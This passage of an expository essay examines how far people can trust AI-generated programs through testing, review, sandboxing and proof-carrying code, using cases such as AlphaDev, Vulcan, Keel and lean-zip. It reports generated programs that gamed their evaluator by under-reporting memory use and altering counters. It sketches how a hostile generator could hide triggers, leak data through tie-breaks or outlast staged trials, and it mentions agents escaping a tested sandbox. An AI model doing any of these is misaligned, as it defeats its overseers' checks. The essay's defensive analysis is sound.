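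Marco Gelmi, one of AlphaDev's developers, submitted the code as a patch titled *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). Reviewers could read in the patch's description on LLVM's site that reinforcement learning had generated the functions, and the description included results of speed tests on three kinds of processor. A copy of the record on GitLink lists two individual reviewers and the library's review group. The review took at least ten weeks, from January to 8 April 2022, and by the end the patch also changed the library's tests and benchmarks. The code was therefore in the library more than a year before the paper appeared.

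People have maintained the code since. Two years later, one of the reviewers proposed a reorganisation in Klauser (2024), *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, which keeps AlphaDev's step along with a comment stating the assumption about B and C. The library uses the special routines only for ordinary numbers with simple comparisons, and older methods for everything else. A copy of the source from May 2026 on Code Browser still contains the special routines.

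AlphaDev is close to the best case for a generated program because the tests could cover every input order, the new idea can be explained in one sentence, and people rewrote the code before anyone used it.

### When the model writes more of the system

In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a language model has more freedom. They began with caches, which keep copies of data that someone may soon need again. When a cache is full, an eviction rule chooses what to remove. The simplest rule, first in, first out (FIFO), removes whatever has been there longest. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write better rules for an existing cache simulator and tested them on ten recorded workloads.

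| What the model could do | Improvement of the best rule over FIFO | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Write a whole eviction program, refined over 50 rounds | 1.2 to 13.7%, after repairs | several programs under-reported their memory use |
| Edit the simulator's code freely, in ten separate attempts | 0.2 to 23% | four programs changed counters they should only have read, and one had a memory bug |
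| Choose one of eight objects that an old rule had picked | 0.05 to 7.8% | none |

In the first experiment, programs declared 16 bytes for each object's records but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than would have fit, which raised the programs' scores. The best-scoring program was one of these, so the search had again rewarded benefiting from a flaw in its evaluator.

The memory bug in the second experiment is more worrying for deployment. The program could release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a system and sometimes lets an attacker take it over. The tests never triggered the bug, so the program passed.

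The last arrangement avoided these problems, but it hardly helped. The old rule on its own already improved on FIFO by 0.04 to 7.5%.

Vulcan is a compromise in which the model writes only a short function that scores an object or computes a single number, while trusted code collects the data, keeps any history and carries out the decision. The model writes the function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. A valid Anvil function has no memory errors or leaks and eventually finishes, provided the same is true of the trusted functions it calls. Vulcan and the Anvil compiler add about 7,000 lines to the trusted base, and each new task took another 62 to 104.

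The compromise reduced performance less than one might expect. One task was to schedule jobs on spare cloud machines, which are cheap but which the provider can take back at any time. Over 21,600 simulated jobs, Vulcan's rule saved 4.9 times as much as the best rule designed by people, and 1.7 times as much as one from an unrestricted search. When jobs could also move between regions, Vulcan's rule saved about 7% less than the one from the unrestricted search. Vulcan also produced 32 caching rules for different workloads and cache settings. They beat all nine established methods in two cases and ranked in the top three in 13.

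Anvil doesn't guarantee that a decision is good. A valid function could give the lowest score to the most useful object every time. Anvil does guarantee that a function eventually finishes, but this could take far too long. Three nested loops of a million rounds each would take about 30 years at a billion rounds per second, so a deployed function also needs a time limit.

### What a program carries and what it decides

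A 2,000-byte scheduler can carry at most 16,000 bits of information from the AI that generated it. If each call picks one of 1,000 machines, each choice is worth about 10 bits, and a million calls add up to about 10 million bits.

Once the jobs are known, the program determines every choice. The generator had at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ programs to choose from, so for any given series of jobs it could have produced at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ different series of choices. It therefore can't transmit more than 16,000 bits through the scheduler's choices, even though those choices can amount to 10 million bits.

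A small program can do harm with very little of this capacity. The line

```python
if job.mem == 3141: return worst
```

takes 32 bytes, or 256 bits. It gives the worst machine to every job that requests exactly 3,141 megabytes, and anyone who knows the number can trigger it whenever they like. Tests can't cover every input, and a million test jobs might not include that one.

The program can also pass on data it reads. If four machines are equally good for a job, the program can pick any of them without lowering its score, and the choice carries 2 bits to anyone who can see where the job runs. A million such jobs could reveal 2 million bits about other customers' work. The generator never had this information, so the 16,000-bit limit doesn't apply.

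The k × p bound for short lists is hard to keep small over a million decisions. If each call chooses from 1,000 machines and harms simply add up, the chance of harm over a million calls is at most 1,000,000 × 1,000 × p, where p is the average chance of harm from a single placement. To keep this below one in a thousand, p would have to be below one in a trillion, which few people could show for their own data centre.

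| Scheduler | Most it can carry from the generator | Most it can decide in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bytes, picks from 1,000 machines | 16,000 bits | about 10 million bits |
| The published formula, about 216 characters, picks from 1,000 machines | about 1,700 bits | about 10 million bits |
| A fixed formula with four adjustable weights, picks from 1,000 machines | 16 bits | about 10 million bits |
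| 2,000 bytes, picks from 8 machines | 16,000 bits | 3 million bits |

### Limiting the program

The third row of the table assumes that people write the formula and the generator only sets four weights, each with 16 possible values. That leaves 65,536 possible rules. If a simulation takes one second, a trusted program could test them all in about 18 hours, and nobody would need the generator any more. But people would have to know the right form of the formula. AlphaEvolve's main contribution to the scheduler was the form, in particular the terms m/c and c/m, which penalise an unbalanced fit. Users could take that form from a generated program, check that they understand it, and choose the weights themselves.

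They can also restrict what each call may return, as Borg does when it offers only machines that can run the job. In the cache experiments, limiting the choice to eight objects was safe but nearly worthless. Random sampling seems to be a better compromise. In an example from Dwivedula and colleagues, trusted code picks 32 objects at random from the cache, and the generated function decides which of those to evict. If the cache holds 100,000 objects, the function can evict a particular object with a probability of at most 32 in 100,000 each time, which is 32 times the chance under random eviction. A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee.

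Dwivedula and colleagues used sampling to save time and did not present it as a defence. On one workload from Meta, samples of five objects cut the rule's running time from 15 times FIFO's to 5 times, and the cache worked almost as well. But the protection weakens as evictions accumulate. Over 10,000 evictions with samples of 32, the function would have about a 96% chance of removing its target object.

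To reduce the data leak through equally good machines, trusted code can round the scores and break ties at random. The program can still signal by giving a worse machine a clearly better score, but this lowers the program's performance, and users might notice.

A program that only ranks machines doesn't need network or file access. Blocking that access removes the easiest ways to leak data or change other systems, but it may leave the program unable to store past data. In the cloud scheduling task, Vulcan's rule saved about 2.6 times as much when trusted code supplied it with averages and recent history as when it saw only the latest values. For caches, the history made little difference. The limits on access also have to stay in place after testing. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, runs each candidate in a sandbox with time and memory limits, but that sandbox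 doesn't protect the computer that later runs the winning program.

A fallback handles failures that a computer can recognise. If the scheduling function stops with an error, takes too long or returns something that isn't a number, Borg could use the old rule for that job. This would deal with division by zero. But somebody has to keep the old rule working, and the fallback won't catch a bad score that is still a valid number, such as one that sends a job to the worst machine.

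Introducing the program in stages limits the damage it can do before anyone notices. Engineers might run it on 1% of the machines, compare them with similar machines under the old rule, and expand if nothing goes wrong. After 30,000 jobs without a serious failure, they could be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs, provided later jobs are similar. Staging also delays the benefit, because a rule that saves 0.7% of capacity saves almost nothing while it runs on 1% of the machines. Novikov and colleagues mention the rollout to the whole fleet but don't say whether it was staged.

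A program with a hidden trigger could behave well until the trial is over. It would need an input that indicates when the trial has ended, such as a clock or the number of machines under its control. The published scheduling formula takes only what a job needs and what a machine has free as inputs, so it has no access to the date. Someone who knows about a trigger can also wait for the full rollout before submitting the job that sets it off.

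Testing in stages also helps catch honest mistakes. Dwivedula and colleagues developed rules for moving data between fast and slow memory on a computer that imitated the intended hardware, then tested them on the real hardware. One rule was 14% faster than the best human-designed rule on the program used to develop it, and about as fast on the others. Another rule, developed on a different program, was 4% slower than the human-designed rule on that program. Without the test on real hardware, its users would have deployed the slower rule.

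### Is readable code enough?

Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because engineers can interpret, debug and predict its code. They are right about the comparison, because anyone who reads the scheduling formula can see that it has no clock, no memory and no special case for jobs of 3,141 megabytes. No reasonable number of tests could establish that, and nobody can establish it for a neural network by reading the weights.

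Even this formula is easy to misread, because the published code calls c `cpu_residual`. c is the share that the job takes, and the rule prefers machines with more room left over. A reader who took "residual" in its usual sense, as what is left over, would conclude that the rule prefers machines the job nearly fills. For the job in the earlier example, a machine with 20 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −2.2 and beats the smaller machine's −3. There is no sign that the name was meant to deceive, but a hostile generator could pick misleading names. Reviewers can replace the names with neutral ones before reading, or work through a few examples by hand.

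Longer programs are harder to review. The double release of memory in the cache experiment depends on how several parts of a program interact, and readers easily miss such interactions. Dwivedula and colleagues consider manual review impractical when models write programs in large numbers. Their 32 cache rules cost $272 in model fees, and the two they describe in detail have 29 and 50 lines. Paying someone to read the rules carefully would soon cost more than generating them. Vulcan makes review easier because every function has the same form and can use only data that people have listed.

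People can also read code without seeing at once why it works. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into its next chips. Engineers can still check that a new circuit computes the same function as the old one. They can't check a new scheduling rule this way, because it is supposed to behave differently from the old rule.

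Review was probably enough for the scheduling formula, mainly because its role is limited. The formula takes a few numbers and returns one, and it is used only to choose among machines that can do the job, so even a mistake the reviewers missed would mostly waste capacity. Review doesn't justify the same confidence in a 2,000-byte program that keeps its own records and calls other parts of the system. Google's engineers, LLVM's reviewers and Vulcan's developers were all looking for honest mistakes. None of these projects tested whether reviewers would find a flaw the generator had hidden on purpose.

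## Requiring a proof about the program itself

Users who can't count on reviewers to find a hidden flaw can ask the generator to prove that there isn't one. They choose a rule, such as "never write outside this block of memory", and accept a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rule on every input. After checking the proof, they can delete it. They still keep the whole program, but the rule limits what it can do.

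### Proof-carrying code

The idea is much older than language models. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let applications run their own code inside an operating system's kernel, the core that has full control of the machine. This kind of kernel is unrelated to Lean's. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the general method. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may carry out, what the program can assume when it starts, and what must be true when it ends. The producer writes the program, proves that it follows the policy, and sends both the program and the proof. The receiver checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

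The producer doesn't get to choose the statement. A trusted tool on the receiver's side derives it from the program. In an example from Necula and Lee, an operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program receives the address of one entry. It may read both parts, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. Suppose the program is:

```text
1  load the tag
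2  if the tag is 0, stop
3  write 5 to the data word
4  stop
```

The tool works backwards from the end. Line 4 requires nothing. Line 3 requires a writable data word, but because of line 2 this matters only if the tag isn't 0. Line 1 requires a readable tag. The producer therefore has to prove

(the tag is readable) and (if the tag is not 0, the data word is writable),

which follows directly from the policy. If the producer left out line 2, the statement would be that the data word is always writable. That doesn't follow from the policy, so the producer couldn't prove it. For a program with a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a property that holds every time the loop starts again.

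Requiring a proof suits an untrusted generator because the receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A program altered on its way to the receiver would pass the check only if it still obeyed the policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short programs that select messages arriving from a network. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds. The filters ran faster than filters made safe in other ways because they needed no checks while running. These filters had no loops, and software could generate all the proofs. For programs in general, Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of producing proofs one of the most serious obstacles to using the method. AI systems that write proofs could remove much of that obstacle.

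The policy can still leave much of the program's behavior unspecified. In one of Necula's examples, a routine adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to respect the layout of the data and return an integer, so a routine that returned 0 for every list would also pass. Necula and Lee deliberately left timing out of their model of the processor, so their proofs don't cover it either.

Appel and Felten (2001) noted that the early system enforced only a simple policy about which memory addresses a program could use. They showed how to specify many other policies and how to reason about whether the receiver keeps its side of the agreement. In the example above, the proof is worthless if the operating system passes the program a wrong address.

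### A verified checker for Linux

Linux can load small programs, known as eBPF programs, into its kernel. A built-in verifier analyses each one first and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Because the verifier tracks the range of each value separately, it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte block of memory. The first takes u bytes, and the second starts right after it and takes at most 800 − u, so the second ends by byte 800. But the verifier has only separate ranges for the second record's start and length, each from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the record could reach byte 1,600.

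An earlier research system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), uses proof-carrying code for such cases. Linux generates the condition under which the program would break the rule. In this example, the condition is that u is between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. A solver outside the kernel proves that this condition can never hold, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. The proof for this program has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

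The solver doesn't have to be reliable, but a bug in the checker can endanger the whole machine. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One bug is a rule for comparing products that is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers that computers use. With signed 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so 64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2 even though 64 is greater than 0. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step "proof" that BCF's checker accepted for any condition. They also confirmed that a Linux kernel with this checker accepts forged proofs. Another bug made the checker accept certain kinds of steps without checking them, and 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own test proofs were of these kinds.

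Keel is a replacement for that checker. Cai and colleagues first wrote a simple version in Lean and proved that every step it accepts follows from the condition under test, so if the steps end in a contradiction, the condition must be impossible. They then produced a version in C, because Linux can't include the software that Lean programs need while running. They proved that the C version accepts a proof only if the simple version does, that it has no memory errors, and that it releases all the memory it uses. Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can freeze the machine with a small proof that takes very long to check.

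The C code has about 6,600 lines. The proof that it matches the simple version has 52,398 lines, and the proof of the time and memory limits has another 12,863. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write all three. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems, and rely on Lean to catch mistakes in the proofs. Keel is therefore itself a partly AI-written program that people accept because of a proof.

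These proofs don't cover everything that Keel depends on. Users still have to trust:

- the Linux verifier, which writes the condition
- the formal definitions of computer arithmetic and of the part of C that Keel uses
- the description of the seven Linux functions that Keel calls
- the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler
- Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs

If the Linux verifier writes the wrong condition, for instance, Keel will correctly check a proof of something irrelevant.

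In tests on a modified version of Linux, Keel led to the same decision as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files, most of which were safe to load. Keel rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall. It also handled 64 million randomly altered proofs without crashing or leaking memory. These results come from Keel's developers, who hope Linux will adopt it.

### Why passing tests is not enough

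Kang and Kim explain the difference between a proof and a series of tests by the form of the statement that people want to establish. "This theorem has a proof" is true if there is at least one proof, so a single example settles it. "This program is safe" is a statement about every input. If Viol(P, x, s) means that program P has broken the rule after running on input x for s steps, the statement is

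for all x and all s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call the first kind of statement Σ₁ and the second kind Π₁. Anyone can check one input for a fixed number of steps by running the program. One violation refutes a Π₁ statement, but passed tests prove it only if they cover every case. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a complete list of tests exists. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check.

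There is also no general method for deciding whether a program is safe. Suppose a program Q breaks the rule. For any harmless computation, we can build a new program that carries out the computation and then runs Q. The new program breaks the rule only if the computation finishes. If a method could separate safe programs from unsafe ones, it could also determine which computations finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every computation. Like a prover that stops after a fixed number of attempts, any automatic tester that stops after a computed number of tests will pass infinitely many unsafe programs.

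Someone can still prove that a particular program is safe. Suppose a counter starts at 0, the program adds 2 at each step, and the rule forbids the value 7. The counter starts out even and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never reaches 7, which is odd. "The counter is even" is an invariant: it holds after any number of steps, and we can prove this without running the program. Proof-carrying code gets around Turing's theorem by rejecting any program that comes without a proof, including some that are safe.

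Kang and Kim argue that a sandbox that blocks forbidden actions does not avoid the problem, because users then need to know that every route out of the sandbox passes through the part that does the blocking, which is again a statement about all cases. To attack Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested. They got out through the package registry, a service for downloading software, by combining previously unknown weaknesses.

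Even a valid proof protects a deployed system only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What can happen otherwise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It accepts something that isn't a proof | The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 |
| The logical theory is consistent | It can prove false statements | None known for Lean |
| The definitions express what people mean by "safe" | The program obeys the wrong rule | Forbidding writes to a secret file but not reads |
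| The model matches the deployed system | The proof describes a different system | The package registry in July |

Consistency is enough to meet the second condition, so the theory doesn't have to be right about everything. Suppose the theory proved an unsafe program safe. Some input would make the program break the rule after a certain number of steps, and a proof in the theory could trace the run to show this, so the theory would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore can't prove an unsafe program safe, at least within the model. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency.

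The fourth condition doesn't arise for a theorem in pure mathematics, because a theorem doesn't run on a server. In July, the tests treated the registry only as a way to download packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other machines. A proof based on that model would have been valid, but the agents could still have escaped.

Kang and Kim acknowledge that their argument rests on known results. Besides Turing's theorem, they cite computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and a 2021 paper on the undecidability of containing a superintelligence. Their own contribution is mainly to frame the July attack and OpenAI's October proofs as the same process of proposing and checking, applied to opposite kinds of statement. They also treat "assurance" as something a statement either has or lacks.

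That all-or-nothing view makes sense when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker needs only one input that causes a failure. It is too strict for ordinary mistakes. If a program passes 100 million tests on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, its users know that failures are rare, even though they have no proof that it is safe on every input.

### What the generator can still choose

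One way to compare proofs is to count the behaviours they allow. A packet filter that answers "accept" or "reject" for each of 1,000 kinds of message can behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. A proof of memory safety allows all of them, so the AI's choice of behaviour can carry up to 1,000 bits, or fewer if the program is very short. A proof that the filter always agrees with a trusted filter allows only one behaviour.

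| What the user has proved | What it fixes | What the generator can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | which memory the program may use | the results and the running time |
| A limit on time and memory | the worst case | the results, and any resource use below the limit |
| Equivalence with a trusted program | every result | running time, memory and energy use |

Of these, equivalence guarantees the most about results, and checking it is common in chip design. A checker connects two circuits to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent. Even a small circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

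The processor that Hickey designed with AI agents depends partly on such checks. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files that his software generates. Separate equivalence checkers then confirm that the hardware description given to the chip-making software matches those files, and that the final network of logic gates matches the description. Lean couldn't check these later steps because, in August 2026, no general tool could import hardware descriptions into Lean.

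An equivalence check can't detect errors in the reference it compares against. In the version Hickey submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs generated from artifacts that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from descriptions that agents had written. For those 614, an equivalence check confirms only that the gates do what the agents wrote, which may not be what Hickey wanted.

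The reference is less of a problem when a generator improves an existing circuit. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that when AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the new version had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked correctly. The company did not name the methods, so it is unclear whether they included a complete equivalence proof.

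A program can send information through its running time as well as its results. Suppose a generated routine handles secret keys and always returns the right answer, but takes one millisecond when some bit of the key is 0 and two when it is 1. Anyone who can time it learns one bit per call. Releasing every answer exactly two milliseconds after the call would close this channel, as it does for an oracle, but people usually replace a trusted routine to gain speed, and the delay would cancel much of that gain. For circuits, comparing the outputs at every clock tick also checks their timing, but not the power consumption.

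A new scheduling or packing rule has no reference to match, so users would need a full specification, and "does well on next year's jobs" is not specific enough. Kang and Kim point out that no checker can settle whether a machine has learned a true probability, because the answer depends on the world and not only on mathematical definitions. For the same reason, no checker can settle how well a rule will perform on average on future jobs.

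Users can still prove something about such a rule. In bin packing, for example, trusted code could open a new bin only when the next item fits in none of the open ones, and let the generated rule choose among the open bins. Any two bins together then hold more than one bin's worth of items, because otherwise the first item in the newer bin would have fit in the older one. The bins are therefore more than half full on average, so the rule uses fewer than twice as many bins as the best possible packing.

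This guarantee holds whatever the generated rule does, so users don't need a proof from the generator. But it doesn't help them choose a rule. On simulated loads, FunSearch's program and the common rule both stayed within 4% of the theoretical minimum, so a guarantee of less than 100% excess can't distinguish them. Proofs can rule out disastrous results from heuristic programs, but users still need tests to find the best program.

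### A verified compression program with two bugs

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the new version, called lean-zip. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) names Kim Morrison of Lean FRO as lean-zip's author and reports that Claude Code contributed in about 660 sessions. In slides from March, de Moura described the result as proved for every possible input, rather than tested.

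One of the main theorems states that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than one gigabyte. This is a useful guarantee, but on its own it leaves a great deal open. Two functions that simply copied their input would satisfy it, although they would compress nothing. A compressor could also choose among many compressed files that unpack to the same data, and hide a message in the choice. The theorem covers only files that `compress` has made, whereas people often unpack files from strangers.

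In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on a program it knew to be verified, then had Claude attack what was left. Claude ran 16 automatic testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours. They fed lean-zip 105,823,818 inputs, many malformed, and looked for crashes and memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

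It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Keel's C code doesn't use this runtime.

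The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP archive's list of contents. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part. It accepted the stated size of a compressed file without checking it. When a 156-byte archive listed a file of several billion gigabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the archive.

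Many readers objected to the post's title, arguing that Lean had not proved anything false and that every theorem would still hold once someone fixed the runtime and the archive reader. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that a user who loses money because of a memory error won't care which layer it was in. The post acknowledges that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and compares this to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs only in the unverified parts.

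The objectors are right about the theorems, but anyone who wants to install lean-zip has to judge the whole program. In Kang and Kim's terms, the runtime bug is a failure of the fourth condition, because the proofs wrongly assumed that the runtime behaved correctly. The archive bug is closer to a failure of the third, because the theorems left out something that users would expect of a safe program.

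The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they seem. Lean's design rules out most memory errors in any ordinary program written in it, with or without theorems about what the program does. The tests mainly looked for such errors and hardly checked whether lean-zip returns the right data, so users have to rely on the theorem for that.

In slides from May, de Moura showed the theorem with its one-gigabyte limit and described it as "Round-trip correctness, every compression level, machine-checked." This is more accurate than the March description. People who unpack archives from strangers would need a different theorem, for example that lean-zip never reserves more than a fixed multiple of the archive's actual size plus the user's output limit. Keel's proof of its memory limit shows that such theorems are possible for real code, but someone has to think to ask for them.
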